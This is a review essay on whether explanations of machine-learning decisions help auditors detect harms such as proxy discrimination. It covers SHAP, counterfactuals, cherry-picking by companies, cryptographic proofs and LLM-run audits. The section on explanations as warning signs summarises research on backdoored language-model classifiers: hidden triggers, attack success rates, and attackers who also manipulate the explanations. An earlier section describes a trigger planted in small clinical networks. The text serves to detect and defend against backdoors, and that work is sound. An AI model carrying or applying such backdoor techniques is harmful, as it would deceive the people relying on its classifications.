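
This is good evidence that an explanation can contain much more information than an output. It also gives companies a reason to withhold the most useful explanations, since a rival could use them to copy the model. Yadav and colleagues recognise this conflict and suggest cryptographic proofs, which might let a company prove the answer to an audit question without revealing the model.

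### Explanations of complicated models

Most explanations that auditors receive contain less information than a full gradient or an exact counterfactual. SHAP credits, for example, compare the applicant with an average, but the auditor wants to know what happens when an input changes. The refused applicant's income had a credit of −5, yet a higher income would have raised the score.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied attribution methods, including SHAP, with two properties. The credits assigned to features must add up to the difference between the output and its average, and if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's credit must depend only on its own function. They proved that for any credit and any behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both.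 Without further assumptions, a person who sees only the credit cannot be sure of doing better than guessing whether the feature matters.

To see how much this affects real networks, they trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than chance on the images.

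Bilodeau and colleagues obtained the correct answers for comparison by making 20 copies of each example, changing only the input in question, and looking at the outputs. An auditor could do the same. This direct test can miss an effect that occurs only in a narrow range between the tested values, and a guarantee takes many more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, for a group of ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in output with a probability above 90%.

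Computing attributions can also take many queries. *CAFÉ* (2025) presents a direct test of machine unlearning, the removal of something a model has learned. A full audit took 6,240 to 31,200 queries, 80 to 400 times fewer than SHAP needed for the same test cases. The task is specialised, but the result shows that an auditor who has to compute explanations may need far more queries to do so than to answer the question directly.

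Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, offer a general criterion for whether an explanation adds anything to a prediction. They start with all the models that the recipient considers possible. The prediction for one input $x_0$ rules out every model that disagrees with it, which leaves a set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation may rule out more, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. If $S$ is a random sample of other inputs, the explanation is *informative* when, for a large enough sample,

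$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0.$$

To meet the criterion, an explanation must have some chance of excluding a combination of predictions on the sample that the original prediction left open. Günther and colleagues used a different definition in an earlier version of their paper, based on how well the remaining models could fit random labels. The new criterion is easier to meet, which makes their negative results stronger.

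The paper illustrates this by adding tiny wiggles to a linear function. The function's values hardly change, but its gradient at any one point is now the slope of a wiggle and could be almost anything. The gradient therefore no longer reveals anything about the function's values elsewhere, although it revealed the entire function before the wiggles were added. The paper's other results follow a similar pattern.

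| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose gradients are bounded and change slowly |
| SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that need not be the nearest | Trees of unlimited depth and continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth |
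| Exact nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth and continuous functions |

An exact nearest counterfactual is still informative because it guarantees that the model makes the same decision for everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is. The letter stating that an income of 50 would have been enough does not guarantee this. Günther and colleagues point out that practical methods for finding counterfactuals do not guarantee it either, because they search heuristically. Collecting more explanations does not solve the problem, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

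These theorems do not show that an auditor should prefer outputs to explanations. By the same criterion, a prediction alone for one applicant reveals nothing about a random sample of others if the model may be a tree of unlimited depth. Random testing works with such models because the auditor concludes only how common responsive pairs probably are, which is weaker than knowing the decision on any particular untested pair. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic conclusions from many explanations to future research.

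They recommend that companies supply information about a model's complexity along with its explanations. For example, an auditor who knows that a decision tree has a depth of at most four can draw conclusions from a SHAP explanation that would be unsafe if the depth were unknown. Yadav and colleagues' one-query result depends on the same kind of knowledge.

### An audit of clinical models through queries alone

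In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (November 2026) tested how far an auditor can get without any explanation from the company. They trained models on the records of a large stroke trial, using 25 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Some models predicted death within six months, and others predicted death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, Liu and Yang trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of model built from many small decision trees.

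They made three flawed copies of each of these eight models. One copy predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, such as women with a particular loss of vision. Another reversed the effect of an established risk factor, so that drowsiness, for instance, appeared to protect patients. In the third, the predicted risk rose or fell abruptly at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The subgroup errors and the abrupt changes were large enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27% or 73%.

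OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run calculations and get predictions for any patients it made up, but it had no access to the models' internals. The instructions were the same for clean and flawed copies. They named the three kinds of problem to report but did not mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the reports before the first run.

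GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. It found every faulty subgroup and every abrupt step. All three failures were on one model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the weakest of the chosen risk factors. Repeated runs on the same model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 flawed models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%.

Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 flaws, also through queries alone. They knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own knowledge of those factors. A fairly simple program may be enough once an auditor knows what to look for.

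False alarms were a much bigger problem. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them against the models. Of these, 655 (60%) failed the check, when Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. In a later analysis, most of the failed reports (412) turned out to describe real but small features of the models, nearly all of them steps in the tree-based models. The median feature would move a risk of 50% to about 54%. Another 79 reports held for some patients but not on average. The remaining 164, or 15% of all the reports checked, described something that the analysis could not find in the model.

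Clean models received more reports than flawed ones, averaging 17.3 per run compared with 10.0. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. When it found a planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first, but a user who doesn't know whether a model is flawed cannot rely on the order. On the clean models, the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 runs.

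Liu and Yang did not test an audit in which the company supplied explanations, so they did not measure what explanations would have added. Detection was already at 96%, so explanations could not have revealed many more of these flaws. Explanations might have reduced the false alarms, but many of those concerned steps that really were in the models, and the auditor's difficulty was deciding whether those steps mattered.

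GPT-6 Astra also explained each model by writing a formula that approximated it. On average, these formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 95.9% for a simpler formula fitted by an analyst. GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, so few clinicians could read one and see at once what the model does. But they show that an auditor who can query a model enough times can produce a faithful explanation without the company's help.

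### What access to the weights added

In an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether an auditor benefits from seeing inside a model. They trained a small network on simulated patients after hiding some of the deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. The network therefore underestimated this group's risk. As the auditor, GPT-6 Astra with a calculation tool found the group in all three runs with access to the weights and in all three with predictions alone. On a network without the bias, it raised one false alarm in three runs with the weights and none in three without them.

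On larger simulated networks, with up to 38,401 weights, GPT-6 Astra again did as well without the weights as with them. Its performance depended on being able to run calculations. It became unreliable when it had the weights of a network with 3,457 weights but could not run code. These networks had at most 20 inputs and fairly smooth outputs, which makes them much easier to explore with queries than a language model.

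Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to read the weights of small networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans and find any flaws without running code. Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks but cleared only 2 of 5 healthy ones without being pressed for a final answer. In a separate condition, Claude could not see the weights but could test each network on up to 150 requests that it designed itself. Testing was faster than reading the weights for finding flaws that made a network ignore a rule or use the wrong threshold.

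The hardest flaw for Claude to read from the weights was a hidden trigger, which it found in one of three networks. These networks wrongly approved requests with a missing anatomical structure if the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Queries can also easily miss such a flaw. In Nusrat and Nusrat's test range, about one request in 400 has both features, so 150 random requests would include one only about 31% of the time. An auditor who suspected the trigger could confirm it with a single request. But a language model accepts far more inputs, and a trigger in one could be too rare for any practical number of queries to find.

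## Whether an auditor can rely on an explanation supplied by the audited company

The auditor who settled the loan case with one query had to trust the lender's counterfactual. Yadav and colleagues, who proved that one query was enough, left audits with incorrect explanations to future research. But a company may not need to give an incorrect explanation to mislead an auditor. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the company can choose, from many plausible explanations, one that suits it. The argument has five steps.

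1. In some settings the company and the person who receives the explanation want the same thing, and in others their interests conflict.
2. Many different explanations fit the same decision.
3. The company chooses which of them to give.
4. An examiner can check, at best, whether the explanation agrees with the model's decisions.
5. An examiner with enough access to check this can test the decisions directly and does not need the explanation.

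### When the company has something to lose

Bordt and colleagues call a setting cooperative if everyone involved shares the same goal. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, and so does a company building a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial setting, because the applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal. Decisions on jobs, university places and bail are similar.

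A company can have reason to give honest explanations to people it deals with repeatedly, because they will stop trusting it if its explanations keep proving false. But a rejected applicant usually gets only one letter explaining the decision and has no good way to check whether the explanation is true.

Audits can be cooperative or adversarial. A product team checking its own model wants to find the faults, but a regulator investigating a complaint cannot assume that the company wants them found. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify, because a company may want to know about a fault without wanting the public to know.

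### Three true explanations of one refusal

The loan rule shows how much a true explanation can leave out. The refused applicant has an income of 45, a debt of 20 and a home in a flagged district, so the score is 15, below the threshold of 20. SHAP explains the score by comparing the applicant with a reference. Suppose half of the lender's applicants come from flagged districts, and the average applicant from either kind of district has an income of 40 and a debt of 10. The lender could use all its applicants as the reference, or only those from flagged districts.

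| Input | Applicant | Average of all applicants | SHAP credit | Average in flagged districts | SHAP credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45 | 40 | +5 | 40 | +5 |
| Debt | 20 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| District flag | 1 | 0.5 | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 15 | 25 | −10 | 20 | −5 |

Both sets of credits are correct. The first explains why this applicant scored 15 when the average applicant scores 25. The second explains why the applicant scored 15 when the average applicant from a flagged district scores 20, which is just enough for the loan. Everyone in the second comparison has the flag, so it cannot account for any difference between their scores. The lender could defend this reference as the fairer one, because it compares people with others in similar districts. But an auditor would be wrong to take the zero to mean that the district plays no part, because the flag lowered the applicant's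 score by 10 points, as it did for everyone in the reference group.

The lender's letter gives a third true explanation, that "an income of 50 would have been enough". This explains what the applicant could do to get the loan.

An auditor looking for discrimination wants to know whether the same person would have got the loan at another address. None of the three explanations shows this. The first at least names the district, but it assigns it only −5, when moving to an unflagged district would raise the score by 10.

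*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on social science research that found that people's everyday explanations say why one thing happened rather than another, so an explanation depends on the alternative they have in mind. *The Explanation Game* (2019) applies this idea to SHAP and concludes that the person receiving the explanation should choose the reference for comparison, because that choice determines which question the explanation answers.

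### How much choice the company has

Besides the reference, a company can choose the explanation method, the method's settings and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues varied the method, the model and the reference in small experiments. For the settings, they cite other research, which found, for example, that LIME's explanations depend on how many altered copies of the input it makes.

For one person in a set of US census records, SHAP attributed a large share of an income prediction to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most credit to capital gains. In a data set on German borrowers, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. Two models trained on diabetes patients' records agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could still explain the same prediction differently for each model. In a simple invented data set with two groups of people, changing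 the reference population from everyone to one group moved almost all of the credit from one input to another.

Most of these results come from individual cases, so they do not measure how often explanations disagree. Bordt and colleagues also accept that different methods measure different things, but they argue that the company decides which of those things to report.

US credit law has long required lenders to give their principal reasons for a refusal. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that such reasons, like counterfactual explanations, highlight some inputs and withhold others, which gives the decision maker "unchecked power" over what the applicant learns. Several studies reviewed in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* have shown that companies can also deliberately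 make explanations misleading.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines when such a choice becomes improper. A criterion ranks all the counterfactuals that the company's models and methods can produce for a person, and the company cherry-picks if it reports any counterfactual other than the one ranked first.

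A company may choose its criterion for selecting a counterfactual explanation after it has seen the possible explanations. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who would have been accepted with a different income, debt or district. These three counterfactuals tie if the criterion is the number of inputs changed. If the criterion is distance, the unit used for money determines whether the change of district ranks first or last. A lender that wants to leave the district out of its letter can therefore find a defensible criterion that allows it to.

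### What an examiner can check

Suppose that refused customers, or a charity acting for them, pool their letters to check whether the explanations match the lender's decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculated how many letters such a group would need. They treat an explanation as a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to match the model $f$ within a region $R_x$ around the customer $x$. The rule's error is the share of people in that region for whom it gives the wrong decision:

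$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr].$$

To estimate this error, the group needs letters from other people in the same region. If the region contains one customer in 1,000, a pool of 1,000 letters will include about one from that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of letters needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the smallest region's share of customers.

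With many inputs, these regions can be tiny. In one constructed example with $d$ inputs, a linear explanation at some points is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, which is less than a billionth when $d = 20$. Pooling letters can work for tabular data with few inputs and for explanations that cover large regions, as anchors often do. The framework leaves out SHAP because it does not define a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also stress that an explanation can pass this check and still mislead.

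An examiner who can send queries is in a better position, because they can test a particular explanation by submitting altered copies of an application. The researchers who caught TikTok and Facebook giving inaccurate reasons had a similar advantage because they controlled the accounts or the ad campaigns. But an examiner who can send queries can also compare the approval rates of two groups directly, using data they choose themselves.

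An examiner who also had the source code and training data could confirm that the company had implemented its explanation method properly. The examiner still could not confirm that the company had chosen the right method, model or reference, because there is no agreed standard for a correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues therefore write that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless", and they advise examiners to test the system themselves, whether or not they also have the code and data.

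A lender has little reason to invent evidence against itself, so an explanation that lists the applicant's district as a factor in a decision is a good lead. The auditor can check it by submitting two applications that differ only in district. An explanation that omits the district is no evidence that the district does not matter. The auditor can use the company's explanations to decide what to test first, but should not skip a test because an explanation leaves a factor out.

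### Taking the choice away from the company

One answer to Bordt and colleagues is to have the auditor compute the explanations. They largely accept this, noting that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods and that what matters is who designs and runs them. An auditor of the loan rule could use a reference applicant who has the same income (45) and debt (20) but lives in an unflagged district. The SHAP credits for income, debt and district are then 0, 0 and −10, which answers the auditor's question exactly, but this calculation is just the paired test from the first section. For complicated models, the auditor would still face the weaknesses of attribution methods that Bilodeau and colleagues found.

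A second answer is to fix the method and the reference before anyone sees the results. Hinns and colleagues tested what an auditor can detect when a company states its procedure in full. They simulated a provider that tried to avoid reporting any counterfactual that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. For each person in a census dataset, the provider ran a randomised search ten times and picked one of the results. The auditor received the model, the code, the random seeds that make each run repeatable, and the provider's stated criterion for picking a result.

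When the provider said it chose the closest counterfactuals, the auditor could repeat the runs and see that some of those reported were not the closest. When the stated criterion was the fewest changed inputs, the auditor found no discrepancies among the first 10 people, but the first 100 included 8 for whom the provider had passed over a counterfactual with fewer changes. An auditor may therefore need a fairly large sample even with full access to the stated procedure.

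Without the seeds, the auditor can only judge whether the explanations look good enough overall. Hinns and colleagues made 100 comparisons between searches that could change any input and searches that could not change sensitive ones. In 25 of them, the restricted search produced counterfactuals with fewer changes on average. So a company that hides sensitive inputs can appear to give better explanations than one that does not.

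Hinns and colleagues recommend that companies declare their seeds in advance and state how many evaluations each search may use. They would also like regulators in fields such as banking to settle on common models, methods and criteria. Repeating a declared run shows that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation, but not that the company tried no other procedures before declaring it. This is less of a problem if a regulator sets the procedure, but the regulator still has to choose well. If a rule prescribed the applicant's own district as the reference, the explanation for every refused applicant would give the flag zero credit.

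Limiting the type of model would also give auditors something to check. Suppose a company says that its model is linear, but its letters tell one group that a higher income would have helped and another that a lower income would have. A linear model gives income a single weight, so the two explanations cannot both be true of it.

### Proving that the company ran the agreed method

Companies often refuse to show auditors their models, which makes it hard for auditors to verify that a company followed an agreed procedure. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to verify LIME explanations while keeping the model secret.

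The bank first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that ties the bank to one set of model weights without revealing them. It can commit to the settings of LIME in the same way or make them public. When a customer applies, the bank returns a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the bank computed the explanation correctly, using the committed model and those LIME settings, without revealing the private data involved.

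LIME uses randomly altered copies of the application, so a bank that controlled the randomness could search for a set of copies that produces the explanation it wants. To prevent this, the bank commits to one random number, the customer supplies another, and the two numbers together determine the copies. The proof also covers the model's output for each copy and the simple model that LIME fits to those outputs.

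Repeating the fit inside the proof would be slow. Instead, the bank supplies a number $g$ that is no greater than the lowest loss any such simple model could achieve. If the bank's simple model has a loss of $\ell(w)$ and the best one has a loss of $\ell(w^*)$, then

$$\ell(w)-\ell(w^*)\leq \ell(w)-g.$$

The proof only has to establish that the right-hand side is small.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three data sets about income and credit, with small neural networks and random forests. For the neural networks, producing a proof for standard LIME took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. A variant that first looks for the nearest point with a different decision, and explains the model there, took almost five minutes per proof. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, so these times are weak evidence of how long proofs would take for large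 models.

The proof shows that the bank ran LIME as agreed, but it does not guarantee that LIME's output answers the auditor's question. For example, when the lender reveals only decisions and the applicant is far above the threshold, LIME gives the district flag a near-zero weight, and a valid proof could accompany that result. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that the system offers no protection if the bank has corrupted the model itself, and suggest that a further proof of how the bank trained the model could address this.

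### Requiring a model that people can read

Rudin proposes requiring interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of relying on post-hoc explanations. If the lender has to publish its rule, the auditor can read the 10-point deduction, and the lender cannot hide it by choosing a different reference. Rudin considers banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would allow black-box models but require companies to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task.

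The main objection to simpler models is that they may make more mistakes. Rudin replies that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. For example, three short rules matched the accuracy of COMPAS. Rudin also thinks companies have a financial reason to prefer black-box models, because a secret formula is easier to sell than a few public rules.

Bordt and colleagues' experiments include some comparisons between complex and simple models. On the German borrower data, a model built from many small decision trees classified about 76% of test cases correctly, and logistic regression about 74%. On the diabetes data, a random forest reached 74% and linear regression 71%. The experiments were not designed to find the best simple model, so the true gaps could be smaller. A lender might still care about two percentage points, and someone has to decide whether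 they justify using an unreadable model.

Bordt and colleagues agree that anyone who wants to leave the company no discretion should forbid black-box models. They expect most of their criticisms not to apply to interpretable models, but they knew of no research that had tested such models in an adversarial setting. A lender using an interpretable model would still choose its inputs. It could, for example, replace the district flag with average local income and publish a rule that looks harmless. The auditor would at least see that input and could check whom it affects.

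Günther and colleagues conjecture that explanations of individual decisions can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple. This would support Rudin's position, because a company that can offer dependable explanations of all its decisions could then probably have offered a readable model instead.

### Treating a poor explanation as a warning sign

An auditor can learn something from an explanation without believing it. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) studies language models that classify texts and give a short reason for each label. An attacker may have planted a backdoor in such a model, so that a hidden trigger in the text produces a label they chose. The label then does not depend on what the text says, and the stated reason may not fit the text.

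Liu and Zou measure this mismatch with a score,

$$D(x)=1-\max\{G_{\text{words}},\,G_{\text{similarity}}\}.$$

$G_{\text{words}}$ is the share of the meaningful words in the reason that also occur in the text, and $G_{\text{similarity}}$ compares the reason's wording with the closest clause of the text. Suppose a customer writes that a package arrived late in a crushed box. A classifier that labels the message as positive and gives the reason "delighted with excellent service" gets the maximum score of 1, because none of those words appear in the message. The auditor sets the threshold using 256 ordinary texts, so that only about 5% of harmless texts should exceed it, and doesn't need to know the trigger.

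The tests covered two models with about 7 billion parameters each, five data sets and four kinds of backdoor. Without screening, the trigger produced the attacker's label at least 98.7% of the time. With screening, fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded in 37 of the 40 combinations, and at most 3.7% of harmless texts were flagged. The three exceptions all involved one model's classification of news articles, where attacks succeeded 50% of the time for one kind of backdoor and 6% and 10% for two others.

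The check was much weaker when the attacker had also manipulated the explanations. Liu and Zou tried this with one model on the news articles. Even with a looser threshold that flagged 10% of harmless texts, the check missed 69% to 92% of attacks. A second check, which tests whether the passages that the model quotes support its label on their own, reduced this to between 46% and 63%. Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates", and recommend using the checks to send suspicious cases to human reviewers.

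## Whether the reasons for a decision reveal a harm

An auditor may learn nothing about a harm from an explanation, even if it is accurate and the company had no chance to slant it, because some harms appear only when someone compares the results of whole groups.

### Harms in decisions and harms in rates

A harm in a decision occurs when a protected attribute, or a proxy for one, changes the outcome for a particular person. The lender's refused applicant suffered this harm, because the same income and debt would have secured the loan at another address. An auditor can prove it with a single applicant by showing that the outcome changes when only the attribute or proxy changes. A harm in rates occurs when one group fares worse than another overall, whatever the reason for each result. To prove this, the auditor needs to know the outcomes of many people and which group each belongs to.

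A faithful explanation can reveal a harm in a decision if it shows what the decision would have been had the protected attribute, or a proxy for it, been different. But a single explanation cannot reveal a harm that appears only in rates across many decisions.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. The audit must report each group's selection rate and the ratios between these rates. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) points out that a candidate who wants to contest a rejection cannot learn from these figures what caused it. A reviewer with tens of thousands of decisions to check also cannot tell from them where to start.

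### A rule that ignores the district

Suppose the lender deletes the flag and approves anyone whose income minus debt is at least 20. Incomes are lower in the flagged districts, so 30% of applicants there are approved, compared with 60% elsewhere. If an auditor resubmits an application with a different district, the decision does not change. If the flag stays in the data with a weight of zero, its SHAP value is zero for every applicant. Every counterfactual explanation accurately cites income or debt.

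The auditor finds the gap only by comparing approval rates:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{approved}\mid\text{flagged district})}{\Pr(\text{approved}\mid\text{elsewhere})}=\frac{0.30}{0.60}=0.5.$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment guidance, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The guidance covers hiring, so the rule is only a rough benchmark for loans. To meet it, the lender would have to approve at least 48% of applicants from the flagged districts.

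One version of SHAP would give the district credit even though the rule never uses it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* defines the expected output, when only some inputs are known, as the average over people who share those inputs. An applicant's district then counts as evidence about income. Suppose half of the applicants come from flagged districts, so 45% of all applicants pass, and treat income minus debt as a single input. For an applicant from a flagged district, revealing the district first lowers the expected approval rate from 45% to 30%. Revealing it second changes nothing, because the other input already determines the decision. The district's credit is the average of −15 and 0, or −7.5 percentage points.

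The version that gave zero fills in unknown values independently, which breaks the link between inputs. An auditor who doesn't know which version the company used could wrongly conclude from −7.5 that the lender deducts points for the district, or from zero that people in both kinds of district fare equally well.

### Whether the gap is a harm

US law has used two standards for discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral policy that disproportionately affects a protected group, even without intent. The old rule probably involved disparate treatment if the lender used the flag as a proxy for ethnicity. The new rule doesn't, unless the lender chose its inputs to exclude the minority.

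Under the disparate-impact standard, a ratio of 0.5 is a reason to investigate. An employer can defend a hiring test by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, as the National Law Review explains. A lender would similarly argue that income and debt predict repayment, and the auditor would ask whether another rule predicts it nearly as well with a smaller gap between groups. Explaining why one applicant was refused would not help answer either question. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, which evaluates tools for consumer lending, found that automated searches for less discriminatory models can improve fairness measures.

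Federal agencies acted against the disparate-impact standard in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from Regulation B, its rule on credit discrimination, from 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was applying the standard unconstitutionally, including in the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The commission has proposed rescinding those guidelines, but Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that this will not end liability for disparate impact in employment. KPMG (2026) reports that the Fair Housing Act and state laws are unchanged. The lender's new rule could therefore comply with Regulation B and still break a state law.

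Lenders may also have less reason to look for such gaps. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, found that lenders had done compliance work mainly because regulators examined them, and that their methods of testing for discrimination varied widely. Cooley reports that one federal banking regulator has deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations.

The moral question does not depend on these changes. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) note that judging a model fair because it ignores protected attributes assumes that differences between groups come from personal choices. Someone who traces the lower incomes to past discrimination will object that the lender's rule passes that discrimination on.

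### What many explanations show together

An auditor who collects explanations for all applicants can learn more than one explanation reveals. Because each applicant's SHAP credits add up to the output's difference from the average, the differences between the two groups' average credits, $\bar\phi_i$, must add up to the gap in approval rates:

$$\sum_i\left(\bar\phi_i^{\,\text{flagged}}-\bar\phi_i^{\,\text{elsewhere}}\right)=0.30-0.60=-0.30.$$

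*Beyond XAI* describes this way of splitting a gap by input. Income might account for 25 of the 30 percentage points, debt for 5 and the district for none, so the auditor would look for alternatives to the income requirement. But the auditor needed everyone's outcome and group to split the gap, and could have found it from those alone. The explanations helped diagnose the harm after the auditor had detected it.

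Counterfactual explanations, pooled by group, can reveal a harm that approval rates don't show. Two groups might have the same approval rate, but refused applicants in one might need an average of 15 more units of income to be approved, and those in the other only 5. Deck and colleagues report that few studies consider such differences in recourse, the steps a refused person could take to get a better result. They also cite a warning that companies can manipulate counterfactual explanations to hide these differences.

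### Proxies and causes

Deck and colleagues argue that a low attribution for a protected attribute is neither sufficient nor necessary for groups to have equal approval rates, although some studies have treated it as a guarantee. The loan rule without the flag shows that it isn't sufficient, because income carries some of the same information as the district. It isn't necessary either, because a lender could add points for applicants from flagged districts until both approval rates were equal. The district would then receive large attributions because the lender was using it to close the gap.

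Deck and colleagues describe a case in which using a protected attribute may be fairer than ignoring it. Students with money can pay for training and retake an entrance exam, so the same score may predict different college results in different groups. A model that includes group membership as an input can adjust for this.

Attributions also cannot show what causes the correlation behind a proxy. In one town, employers might turn away people from flagged districts, so living there lowers a person's income. In another, people with low incomes might move to the flagged districts because rents are lower. Lenders in the two towns could have identical data, rules and attributions. But only applicants from the first town's flagged districts would have earned more, and perhaps got the loan, if they had lived elsewhere.

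*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that researchers cannot establish from observed data alone whether a model's reasoning is fair to different groups. They also need assumptions about what causes what. Deck and colleagues note that these assumptions may not hold in practice. They also cite the objection that a causal analysis that changes only a person's sex treats some traits as effects of sex when those traits are part of what sex means socially.

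### Explanations that guarantee a decision

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, look for proxies using abductive explanations, which rely on logic instead of shares of credit. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about a person that guarantees the same decision for everyone who shares them, with no fact that could be dropped without losing that guarantee. To find one, a program starts with all the facts about the person and tries deleting each in turn. It restores a fact if someone who matches the remaining ones could get a different decision.

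Earlier researchers proved that changing a protected attribute would change a decision exactly when every abductive explanation of that decision includes the attribute. Sonna and Grastien add background knowledge about which combinations of facts occur among real people. Their example is Yahya, a man with a good credit rating. The explanation of his rating includes his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, and the facts that he is single and borrowing for a car. It leaves out his sex, but the German credit data contain no single woman borrowing for a car. The explanation therefore fits only men, and Sonna and Grastien class it as a factor in proxy discrimination.

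They also prove that when a proxy exists, two models can make the same decision for every real person even though only one counts as biased under the usual definition. For example, one rule might approve single people who borrow for a car, and another only single men who do. If all the single people in the data who borrow for a car are men, the two rules make the same decisions for everyone in the data, but only the second depends on sex.

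By this definition, a proxy must let an observer deduce the protected attribute with certainty in some context. If both kinds of district have people at every level of income, income is not a proxy, and the method would not flag the rule that approves 30% of one group and 60% of the other. The background knowledge may also be true only of the data set, since single women do buy cars. Sonna and Grastien offer worked examples as a proof of concept, so there is no evidence yet of how often the method finds real discrimination.

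### An audit of one decision at a time

Barach's method runs a paired test on every decision. It compares the score of a candidate $x$ with that of $x'$, the same candidate with the protected attributes and their close proxies set to the values of the advantaged group. The difference is the shift,

$$\Delta(x)=s(x)-s(x'),$$

and the method flags the decision if the two scores lead to different outcomes.

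Barach's main test used US census data, with an income above $50,000 standing in for selection. Despite the paper's title, Barach did not use hiring records. Barach trained a logistic regression on education, working hours and type of employment, plus sex, race and whether the person was 40 or older. Changing the last three altered 8.0% of the 14,653 test decisions.

Barach then compared four ways of ranking the decisions, each meant to put the altered ones first. The score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen altered decision ranks above a randomly chosen unaltered one, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

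| Ranking by | Score |
|---|---|
| Size of the shift | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the threshold | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected attributes' share of the total attribution | 0.265 |

The attribution share did worse than guessing because it does not account for how close a candidate is to the threshold. Consider two applicants from flagged districts under the lender's original rule, when the average applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 15 and a flag of 0.3. The first applicant has exactly the average income and debt, so the flag receives all of the credit. This applicant scores 25 and gets the loan, but would also get it without the flag. The second has an income of 90 and a debt of 65. The credits are +40, −50 and −7, so the flag's share is only 7%, but it lowers the score from 25 to 15 and the lender refuses the loan. The flag lowers both scores by 10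 points, so the auditor has to compare each applicant's decision with and without the flag.

The 0.963 is less impressive than it looks because Barach defined the altered decisions by the same pair of queries that produces the shift. An auditor who has made those queries already knows which decisions changed. The ranking is more useful for choosing which decisions to review first. Only 0.90% of decisions were rejections that would have been acceptances with the advantaged group's values. A reviewer who checked the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would see 55% of these rejections, compared with 6% when choosing by group membership. To find 80% of them, the reviewer would have to check 34% of all decisions.

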